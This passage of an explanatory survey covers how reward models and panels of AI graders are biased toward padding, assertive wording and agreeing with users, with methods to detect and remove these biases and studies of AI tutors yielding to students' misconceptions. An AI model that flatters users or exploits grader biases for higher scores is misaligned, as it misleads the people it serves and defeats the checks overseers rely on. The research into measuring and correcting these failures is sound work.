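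In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the explainer's hypothesis is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that put a direct answer before any context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75.

Most explanations fail this test, even when they sound plausible. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on which of three reward models it was explaining. He and colleagues then trained smaller explainers to prefer explanations that had passed over ones that had failed. On new pairs, 38% to 48% of the smaller explainers' explanations passed, up from 25% to 40% before the training.

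Even these rates include some luck, since an edit counts as a success if it moves the score in the right direction by any amount. If an irrelevant edit is equally likely to raise or lower the score, a useless explanation passes both tests 25% of the time. If 44% of explanations pass, including every correct one, then about 25% of all explanations are correct and another 19% passed by chance. The share of lucky passes could be higher still, because removing almost anything from a good answer may lower its score. Requiring a minimum change in score, or repeating the edits on several answers, would filter out many of the lucky passes.

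To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice. GPT-5.5 then grouped these into six possible biases:

- padding;
- polished or prestigious language;
- restating the user's details or feelings;
- broadening the scope of the answer;
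- assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The third bias is the closest to sycophancy. Fifty pairs are too few to show how common any of these biases is, and a disagreement with one human choice may be due to a mistake by the human.

Retraining gives some further evidence that the six biases are real. He and colleagues added them to rejected answers and trained the reward model to keep ranking those answers lower. Its accuracy on Zhou and colleagues' bias benchmark rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On a second benchmark, which uses answers designed to exploit reward models, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, but ordinary data alone raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain did not depend on the biased examples.

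### Finding and removing a direction

Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe looks for a pattern in these states that corresponds to a feature such as length. Fein and colleagues use the difference of means. They take the average state of answers with the feature, $\bar h^+$, subtract the average state of answers without it, $\bar h^-$, and scale the result to length 1:

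$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^- \rVert}$$

To remove the feature, they subtract from each state $h$ the part that lies along $p$, an operation called null-space projection:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Real states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the average state of verbose answers minus the average state of concise ones is (3, 4). This difference has length 5, so $p$ is (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the score is the first number of the state plus half the second.

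| Answer | State | Score | $p \cdot h$ | State after removal | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Padded | (5, 5) | 7.5 | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.5 |
| Agreeable (wrong) | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 2.2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | −0.2 |

The padded answer loses its advantage over the short one, and both still score higher than the wrong answer. This works because padding moves the state only along $p$, while correctness also moves it in another direction. If adding a useful fact also moved the short answer's state along $p$, say to (3.5, 3), the projection would cancel the reward for that fact too.

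### Removing length

Fein and colleagues built their length probe from the verbose and concise correct solutions in their GSM8K experiment. The table shows how much verbosity changed the reward models' accuracy on those problems, along with two measures from RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark that was not used to build the probe. Each cell gives the values before and after removal.

| Reward model | Effect of verbosity on accuracy (points) | Rank correlation of length and score | RewardBench 2 accuracy |
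|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |

For DeBERTa, removing a single direction eliminated nearly all of the bias and most of the correlation. Accuracy fell only slightly, but this is weak evidence that the projection preserves useful information, because DeBERTa's accuracy was already close to chance. Chance is about 25% on RewardBench 2, where most items require picking the best of four answers. The newer models provide better evidence, since they kept nearly all of a much higher accuracy.

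For those models, the correlation between length and score rose, as it should when a correction removes a penalty on long answers. A developer who looked only at the pooled correlation would conclude that the correction had made AllenAI's model worse, even though the model's penalty on verbose correct solutions had shrunk by about three-quarters.

The same problem appeared when Fein and colleagues compared their projection with a method by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the effect of length across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval answers, the subtraction cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average within prompts rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. The projection reduced the within-prompt average to about 0.04. For this test, Fein and colleagues built new probes from the longest and shortest answers to other AlpacaEval prompts, so the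 result doesn't show that a probe built on mathematics works for open-ended writing.

In best-of-64 on new GSM8K problems, the projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models' scores had barely correlated with length on these answers, so there was little to correct.

Projection also at least partly removed a preference for answers in certain positions in a list and a penalty for hedging. Before projection, starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. Afterward, the loss was below 2 points for every model.

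### Removing agreement

For agreement, Fein and colleagues compared answers that matched a user's suggestion with answers that did not. Removing this direction gave much worse results. For AllenAI's model, the shares of questions on which it sided with the user were:

| Questions | User wrong, before → after | User right, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
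| Academic subjects | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| General knowledge | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| Mixed reasoning | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

The first column of figures covers questions the model answered correctly without a suggestion, and the second covers questions it got wrong. If the projection had removed only the effect of the suggestion, the model would have returned to its original choices, and both shares would have fallen to zero. Instead, the model lost most of its helpful agreement and kept much of its harmful agreement. Harmful agreement even increased on the mathematics questions, so the projection must have disturbed something besides agreement.

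The other models mostly showed a similar trade-off. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on mixed reasoning, agreement with wrong users fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but agreement with right users fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

Fein and colleagues therefore divide biases into low-complexity ones, which a linear correction can largely remove, and high-complexity ones, which resist it. They also trained a simple linear classifier to separate pairs of groups using the models' hidden states, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For verbose and concise answers, it scored at least 0.996 on the four newer models and 0.837 on DeBERTa. After they removed one direction from the hidden states, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.77. For agreement with wrong users and agreement with right users, the classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 even before any removal. If the hidden states barely distinguish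 the two kinds of agreement, a correction along one direction can hardly reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with right users.

### Interpreting a probe

A reward model can represent length without using it in the score, so a probe that detects length is not enough to show a length bias. Evidence of a bias comes from removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the scores change as predicted. Even then, the direction includes whatever else differed between the two groups of answers used to find it. If the verbose solutions had more mistakes in their working, part of what Fein and colleagues removed was a penalty for mistakes.

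A reward model can represent a feature without using it, which may explain the modest results of Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They looked for individual neurons whose activity correlated with length or one of four other style features, and fixed those neurons at their median values. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, this raised the accuracy of a reward model called FsfairX only from 77.9% to 78.0%. Simply subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1%, but lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on pairs where the better answer was longer.

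A failed probe does not show that a bias is absent. Behavioural tests had already established that these reward models favour agreement. The probe may have failed because the bias is spread over many directions, because it depends on combinations of features, or because the contrasting answers were poorly chosen. Fein and colleagues also examined only the last layer, whereas the neurons that Shinoda and colleagues identified were mostly in early layers.

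A different linear correction may succeed where this one failed. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the weights that turn the final hidden state into a score. In the two-number example, changing the weights from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3) would give the same scores as the projection. But *BiasReducer* uses controlled rewrites to help find the directions, limits how much each adjustment may reduce accuracy, and chooses the adjustments separately for each dataset. Policies trained on the corrected scores were less wordy and less sycophantic, according to an AI grader, with answers of similar quality. This suggests that a linear correction can reduce some forms of sycophancy. Fein and colleagues' result can still hold, because a policy can become less flattering overall even if its reward model still cannot distinguish a user's good suggestion from a bad one. Even after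 a successful correction, training may bring the bias back in another form.

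## What disagreement between graders can show in theory

The methods described so far test one grader at a time. Many developers average the scores of a panel of graders, hoping that one grader's mistakes will cancel another's. A panel also provides a new kind of evidence, because its members sometimes disagree about the same answer. However, neither disagreement nor agreement reliably shows whether the graders are biased.

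### Shared and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each score into parts. Suppose a panel has $J$ graders that use a common scale. The score that grader $j$ gives to answer $a$ on prompt $x$ is:

$$r_j(x,a) = q(x,a) + b_j(x) + c(x,a) + u_j(x,a)$$

$q$ is the answer's quality. The offset $b_j$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cannot change which answer the grader ranks first. The whole panel makes the shared error $c$, and only grader $j$ makes the individual error $u_j$. Both errors average zero over the answers to a prompt and are independent of each other. Extra points for padded answers are part of $c$ if every grader gives them, and part of $u_j$ if only grader $j$ does.

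Apart from the offset, the error of the panel's mean score is $c + \bar u$, where $\bar u$ is the average of the individual errors. Averaging leaves $c$ unchanged but shrinks the variance of the individual part by a factor of $J$:

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the graders' scores and the panel's mean. Quality and shared error appear in every score and also in the mean, so they cancel. If the graders have the same offset, only $u_j - \bar u$ remains, and the expected disagreement is:

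$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \text{Var}(u) - \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

The shared error affects the accuracy of the mean but not the disagreement. Two panels of four graders show the consequence:

| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly shared errors | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Mostly individual errors | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.675 |

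The panel whose graders disagree more than twice as much has less than half the error variance. Adding more graders of the same kind to the other panel could never bring its error variance below 0.6. Shared errors this large are realistic. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine AI graders carried about as much information as two independent ones.

In both rows, the last two columns add up to 1. This is because the squared error of a panel's mean score equals the average squared error of its graders minus their disagreement. Krogh and Vedelsby proved this identity in 1994, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends it to other measures of error. Every grader in both panels has an error variance of 1, so the mean of the panel with more disagreement must have the lower squared error.

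The comparison holds only if the members are equally accurate. With $\text{Var}(c) = 0.1$ and $\text{Var}(u) = 3$, disagreement rises to 2.25, but the mean's error variance is 0.85, higher than for either panel in the table. For this reason, Wood and colleagues advise against simply maximising disagreement.

Reward model scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which would count as disagreement even between two models that rank the answers identically. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) point out that these constants also make the median or minimum of several models' scores meaningless. They therefore trained their reward models so that the scores of the two answers in each pair add up to roughly zero. If the models are already trained, a developer can subtract each grader's average score for the prompt before measuring disagreement.

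### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the panel's scores can recover the shared error without further assumptions. The proof takes three steps:

1. Choose any quantity $h(x,a)$ that varies between answers but averages zero over the answers to each prompt. It could be a bonus for length.
2. Suppose that the true quality is $q + h$ instead of $q$, and that the shared error is $c - h$ instead of $c$.
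3. Add the parts together again. The $h$ cancels, so every grader gives every answer exactly the same score as before.

The two accounts differ on which answers are good and how wrong the panel is, but they predict identical scores, and therefore the same averages, correlations and disagreement.

Suppose three graders score the short and padded answers about boiling water:

| | Short answer | Padded answer |
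|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three graders | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.7, 1.7, 1.7 |
| Mean score | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| If all three favour length: quality | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| If all three favour length: shared error | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| If none favours length: quality | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| If none favours length: shared error | 0 | 0 |

The graders agree perfectly on the padded answer, which could mean either that the answer is better or that they share a bias toward length. A reader can tell that the padding adds nothing by reading the answers, but not from the scores alone. Adding a hundred graders with the same bias would make the panel look more certain but wouldn't help determine which explanation is right.

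Eisenstein and colleagues observed shared errors of this kind, which averaging the scores of several reward models could not remove. They built panels of five reward models whose training had differed from the start, and used a panel's average score to train a policy to summarise Reddit posts. The summaries became about twice as long, and they also grew substantially when the policy was trained on any one member's scores. On another task, which rewarded factual consistency, every policy trained on a single member's scores learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

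Disagreement can still prove that at least one grader is wrong, because two conflicting verdicts on the same answer can't both be correct. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into an alarm by working out which accuracy levels are logically possible given the graders' verdicts. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) applies the method to 25 comparisons, each with three possible verdicts (first answer better, second better or tie). The disagreements showed that the graders could not all be more than about 46% accurate on every kind of verdict. The alarm has no false positives, but it cannot detect errors when the graders agree.

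Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, detect some shared errors by asking models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, even if we don't know which claim is true. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims accepted by both models in the median pair were false. Contradictions alone could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

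The remaining errors were consistent, with both models accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. Length bias would probably produce consistent errors too. A grader that calls the padded answer better than the short one would also deny that the short one is better, so the check would find no contradiction.

Another option is to make assumptions about the errors. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, look for several hidden factors behind a panel's scores and, for continuous scores, treat the strongest one as quality. Weaker factors, such as a preference for wordy answers, count as bias. Across 12 benchmarks, the method reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining scores. However, it could mistake length for quality if length influenced the panel more than quality did. Where the assumption may fail, the researchers suggest checking it against a small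 set of human ratings.

### One anchor, two anchors

An anchor is a measure of quality from outside the panel of graders, such as a human label or the output of a program that compares an answer with the known solution. Subtracting a perfect anchor from the panel's mean score would leave only the panel's error and its offset.

Most anchors have errors too. If the anchor's score is $q + \eta$, subtracting it from the graders' mean leaves $c + \bar u - \eta$, apart from the offset. Every grader is compared with the same anchor, so $\eta$ enters all their estimated errors equally and looks exactly like a shared error. If $\eta$ is independent of the graders' errors, it adds $\text{Var}(\eta)$ to the estimated error variance. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, a four-grader mean had a true error variance of 0.625, but the estimate was 1.626 when the anchor had a noise variance of 1.

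A second anchor can remove this inflation. Measure the panel's error against each anchor separately, then take the covariance of the two results:

$$\text{Cov}(c + \bar u - \eta_1,\; c + \bar u - \eta_2) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}$$

The anchor errors drop out because they are independent of each other and of the graders' errors. In the simulation, the two-anchor estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

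This works only if the errors are independent. If both anchors reward length exactly as the panel does, so that $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = c$, the shared error cancels out of both comparisons and only $\text{Var}(u)/J$ is left. The panel with mostly shared errors would then appear to have an error variance of 0.10 instead of 0.70.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to estimate how much of the panel's bias each anchor shares. The method needs at least two graders and two anchors. Let $K$ be the covariance between two graders' scores, $P$ the covariance between the two anchors, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ the covariances between the panel's mean and each anchor. If a single shared error accounts for all the dependence that quality does not, the variance of true quality is:

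$$\text{Var}(q) = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the shared error has a variance of 0.6. One anchor has none of the shared error and the other has half of it. Then $K = 1.6$, $P = 1$, $M_1 = 1$ and $M_2 = 1.3$, and the formula gives $0.3/0.3 = 1$, the correct value. If both anchors have all of the shared error, all four covariances are 1.6 and the formula gives 0/0, because the data can't distinguish bias from quality. Sunkavalli shows more generally that the method counts any additional bias as quality if it affects graders and anchors equally.

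The method also includes a test of whether its assumptions fit a panel. Both real panels, three people rating 431 stories and six AI graders from different providers, failed it. Sunkavalli applied the estimator to the AI graders anyway, using artificial anchors built to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the shared error. It estimated these correlations as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible. Trusting one anchor can be just as misleading. In a simulation, the trusted anchor's errors had a correlation of 0.6 with the panel's shared error, which made a second anchor with a correlation of 0.5 appear to have none.

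### Testing the theory on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on real answers. They took five reward models from three model families and formed all 31 possible panels, from single models to the full five. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers measured quality with an exact check of the final answer and reserved 120 problems for the final test.

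Choosing answers by the full panel's mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the test problems, compared with 7.5% for the reward model that had looked best beforehand. These rates are low because only 3% of the small model's answers were correct. On average, using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also clearly reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including CARE, did not pick reliably better answers than the plain mean. These results fit the theory, in which averaging removes individual errors, but they cover only one task and one weak policy.

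A second experiment used two reward models from different families as anchors for the same answers. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact check was available. A developer who audited open-ended answers with only one of these anchors could therefore reach a conclusion that the other contradicted.

The researchers also derived a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how much quality best-of-N can lose because of the panel's errors. To calculate it, they estimate the error variance from pairs of answers to the same prompt, using two anchors, and then add an allowance for the limited number of pairs. On the mathematics problems, the anchors were the exact check and a reward model. With 80 pairs, the typical variance estimate was 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61.

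As a result, the guaranteed upper limit on the loss was 1, the largest possible loss, in all 855 combinations of panel, selection rule and number of answers. The researchers call this guarantee "valid but uninformative". The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. With that many checked answers, a developer could instead measure directly how often the panel picks a wrong one.

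### Comparing the length biases of two graders

Disagreement is more useful when the tester suspects a particular bias. The following method is a derivation from the error model, not one of Afrin and Shihab's results. Suppose grader $j$ adds $\beta_j$ points for every 100 words, regardless of what they say, and let $v_j$ be the rest of its error. Take two answers to the same prompt, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change from one to the other. The offsets cancel, and the change in each grader's score is:

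$$\Delta r_j = \Delta q + \beta_j\,\Delta L + \Delta v_j$$

Subtracting one grader's change from the other's removes quality as well:

$$\Delta r_1 - \Delta r_2 = (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,\Delta L + (\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)$$

Regressing the left-hand side on the length difference $\Delta L$ over many pairs of answers therefore estimates $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. Unlike a correlation between length and score, this estimate is not distorted when longer answers are better, because any real improvement raises both graders' scores equally and cancels out.

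However, the regression cannot estimate either bias separately. Suppose that for every extra 100 words, grader A's score rises by 1.5 points and grader B's by 1.2. The slope is 0.3, which fits all of these accounts:

| Quality gained per 100 words | Length bias of A | Length bias of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.3 |

Either grader could be the unbiased one, or both could be biased. The scores can't be used to tell which, because they would be the same if some of the points attributed to quality were instead a length bonus that both graders share. A slope of zero means only that the two graders have the same length bias.

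The method also requires both graders to track quality on the same scale. If A gives one point for each unit of quality and B gives half a point, the gap between their scores grows as answers improve. If longer answers are better, the regression will then show a difference in length bias even when neither grader is biased. Calibrating both graders on answers of similar length and known quality is safer than rescaling their scores to the same spread, because length bias itself widens the spread. The remaining errors must also be unrelated to length, which would fail if, for example, only one grader could detect the mistakes that tend to occur in long answers.

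If an anchor replaces the second grader, the slope is the grader's length bias minus the anchor's. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated scores for 120 short requests by learners of English. Every simulated AI grader had a built-in preference for length, and the simulated human raters had none. The AI graders' average correlated at 0.88 with the human average, and each grader was highly consistent across repeated scorings, but neither check revealed the bias. Regressing the difference between the AI and human scores on length revealed it, with a slope of 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length (about 9.5 words). *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a similar regression on real scores, with a separate length term for each AI grader, and also finds that the graders favour length relative to human ratings.

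The same derivation works for sycophancy if we replace length with a label for whether the answer sides with the user. The slope then estimates how much more one grader rewards agreement with the user than the other grader does.

Comparing graders can reveal sycophancy or length bias only if the graders differ in that bias. In the experiments by Fein and colleagues, DeBERTa favoured verbose solutions while AllenAI's model penalised them, so a regression on their scores should show a clear difference once the scores are on the same scale. Two of the Skywork models penalised verbose solutions by similar amounts, so comparing them might show almost nothing even though both are biased.

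Choosing graders from different model families doesn't guarantee that they will share fewer errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read two models' verdicts from their internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations.

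A tester should therefore use counterfactual pairs to measure how each grader responds to length or agreement, then choose graders that respond differently. If one of them shows almost no length bias in those tests, the slope directly estimates the other's bias. The grader with almost no length bias can make many other mistakes and still serve as a reference for length, as long as those mistakes are unrelated to length and both graders use the same scale.

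## What panels of AI graders show in practice

A developer with labelled answers can measure how often the members of a panel make the same mistakes. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured this for nine AI graders from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

### Nine graders, about two votes

The main tasks tested language inference, not sycophancy or length bias. On the main dataset, MNLI, a grader reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli scored each grader's verdicts on 1,000 items as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlated the scores for all 36 pairs of graders. The average correlation was 0.391.

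The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the panel. If $k$ graders have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of their mean error is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big(1 + (k-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

The mean error of $n$ independent graders has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives:

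$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As the panel grows, the number of independent graders it is worth approaches $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6, so adding similar graders could never make it worth three. Panels of five of the nine graders were already worth 1.96 on average.

Choosing graders from different developers hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.389 between graders from different developers and about 0.44 between graders from the same developer. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. A panel of the most accurate grader from each developer had an effective number of only 1.93. Asking all nine graders to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

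### Comparison with independent voting

Majority voting works better when graders make independent mistakes. If three graders are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 70% of the time.

Kohli simulated how accurate the nine graders' majority vote would be if they voted independently. The simulation sorts the items into three levels of difficulty, based on how much the human annotators disagreed, and measures how often each grader gives each label for every correct label and level of difficulty. If a grader labels 70% of hard "neutral" items correctly and calls the rest contradictions, its simulated vote on each such item has a 70% chance of being "neutral" and a 30% chance of being "contradiction", whatever the other graders vote. After 10,000 simulated votes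 per item, the majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single grader 71.8%.

All nine graders gave the same label on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If they had voted independently, about 0.02% of these unanimous labels would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than majority labels on items with at least one dissenter, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

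Some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, 36 of which were among the third that people disagreed about most. But the effective number of graders was only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the graders compared pairs of answers with definite labels.

Kohli also tested whether better ways of combining the votes would help:

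| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of graders | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent vote | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

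Dawid–Skene estimates each grader's error rates without labels, by comparing its verdicts with an estimated consensus. If most graders share a mistake, the consensus is wrong, and the graders that avoided the mistake look unreliable. Weighting votes by accuracy, which requires labels, made little difference on MNLI because the nine graders had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%. On 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items, at least one grader was right, but the votes didn't show which one to trust. A method that also accounted for correlations between graders gained 1.4 points on RewardBench and lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI.

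Choosing the best single grader also requires labels, and the best one differed between datasets. These results don't show how often graders share a length or sycophancy bias. The graders on a panel could make mostly independent errors and still share a preference for padded answers.

### Shared and opposing biases in other panels

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a comparison of ways to reduce grader bias, tested whether five graders preferred answers expanded with filler. Three did, with scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). These graders would often disagree about a padded answer, which could alert a developer to the bias, but a majority vote could still favour the padding because three of the five do.

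When graders share a tendency, their agreement can be mistaken for evidence that they are right. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI graders and people rated how verbose other models were. The AI ratings correlated with answer length at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. This suggests that the AI graders relied on length much more than people did, though that isn't a length bias in itself, because length is a legitimate part of verbosity.

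Shared errors also appear in tasks closer to ordinary grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had three AI graders judge 84 items that a specialised decision model had confidently got wrong. The graders repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The human raters had disagreed among themselves on most of these items, so some of the labels may be debatable. But the physicians had been unanimous on the 12 items from a medical benchmark.

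In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), AI graders predicted the outcomes of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of a product on real users. Graders that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real outcomes. A developer can make the same comparison on any labelled sample before treating graders' agreement as evidence that they are right.

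### Using disagreement to find sycophancy

Disagreement between graders can still show people which answers most need checking. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested two AI tutors, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each conversation, a student stated a misconception, the tutor replied and the student pushed back. For example, after a correction about boiling water, the student might answer, "But my notes say it boils hotter in the mountains." The same two models then graded the tutor's second reply, either passing it or flagging a failure such as giving in to the student.

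| Graders' verdicts | Answers | Usable answers checked by the authors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 530 | 530 | 520 sycophantic, 10 passes |
| Agreed | 3,999 | 98, chosen at random | 10 passes overturned as sycophantic |

The authors judged 98% of the disputed answers to be sycophantic, so disagreement between the graders was a very reliable sign of failure. They settled these labels by discussion, and other reviewers might draw the line elsewhere. In nearly all the disputes, Claude had flagged the answer and GPT-5.2 had passed it. Claude flagged 634 answers in total, while GPT-5.2 flagged 120, none of them from the GPT-5.2 tutor. But GPT-5.2 also missed most of the Claude tutor's failures, so general leniency probably explains more of this pattern than favouritism towards its own answers.

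Agreement hid many more failures. The graders agreed on 3,999 of the 4,529 usable answers, and their individual counts imply that they both passed about 3,890 of these. If 10 in 98 of those passes were really sycophantic, as in the checked sample, the total is:

$$3{,}890 \times \frac{10}{98} \approx 400$$

The sample is small, so the estimate of 400 has a 95% interval of about 220 to 690. Kasneci and Kasneci report an overall sycophancy rate of 14.1%, which includes the ten overturned passes but not the others that the sample implies. Including the estimated 400 raises the rate to about 23%.

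A developer therefore also has to check a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree. The disputed answers can't be used to estimate how often both graders miss the same failure, and the earlier proof shows that the scores can't either. If both graders had been as lenient as GPT-5.2, there would have been almost no disputes and almost no apparent sycophancy. The sample has to be random because a reviewer who picks out suspicious-looking answers can't use the result to estimate the failure rate among the rest.

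Agreement among graders can be much more reliable on a narrow task. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), six AI graders decided whether cited web pages were relevant to a claim and supported it. They were unanimous on 870 of 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer confirmed all 870. However, the reviewer was checking the graders' decisions rather than labelling the citations from scratch, which makes it easier to accept a mistake. It is also usually easier to tell whether a page supports a claim than whether a kind tutor has conceded too much.

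### Disputes about the definition

Graders may disagree because they apply different standards for what counts as a failure, even when none of them has misread the answer. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) had several AI graders label the same answers from a small model, Phi-3.5 Mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labeled 6.67% of them sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.30%.

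After reading the answers, the researchers suspect that hedging explains much of the gap. Suppose the user asks whether water boils hotter in the mountains, and the model replies, "Altitude affects cooking in several ways, so it's worth experimenting." One grader might pass this reply because it doesn't endorse the false claim, while another might treat it as partial agreement because it doesn't correct the claim. Neither grader is wrong unless the instructions specify whether a reply must correct a false claim or only avoid endorsing it.

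The researchers did not decide which grader was right about the disputed answers, but they also found a simpler cause of disagreement, which was that GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave contradictory labels. It labelled 11.6% of answers to factual questions as both correct and endorsing the misconception, which DeepSeek never did. One of these answers called the idea that camels store water in their humps "a common misconception" and explained that the humps mainly store fat. These contradictory labels made up 16% of GPT-4o-mini's sycophancy labels on the factual questions.

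Asking two separate questions would prevent some of these disputes. A grader could first decide whether the answer endorses the false claim, then whether it corrects it. The hedged reply about altitude does neither, and the developer can decide whether to count that as sycophancy. A program can also send back any answer that a grader marks as doing both.

Leung and colleagues traced many of their disputes to a similar problem. The relevance criterion depended partly on whether the page supported the claim, so it overlapped with the separate criterion for factual support. Graders often split on pages that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim, and adding graders would not have fixed the wording that caused this. Of the 378 disputed decisions, 263 were about relevance.

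### From reward model ensembles to filters

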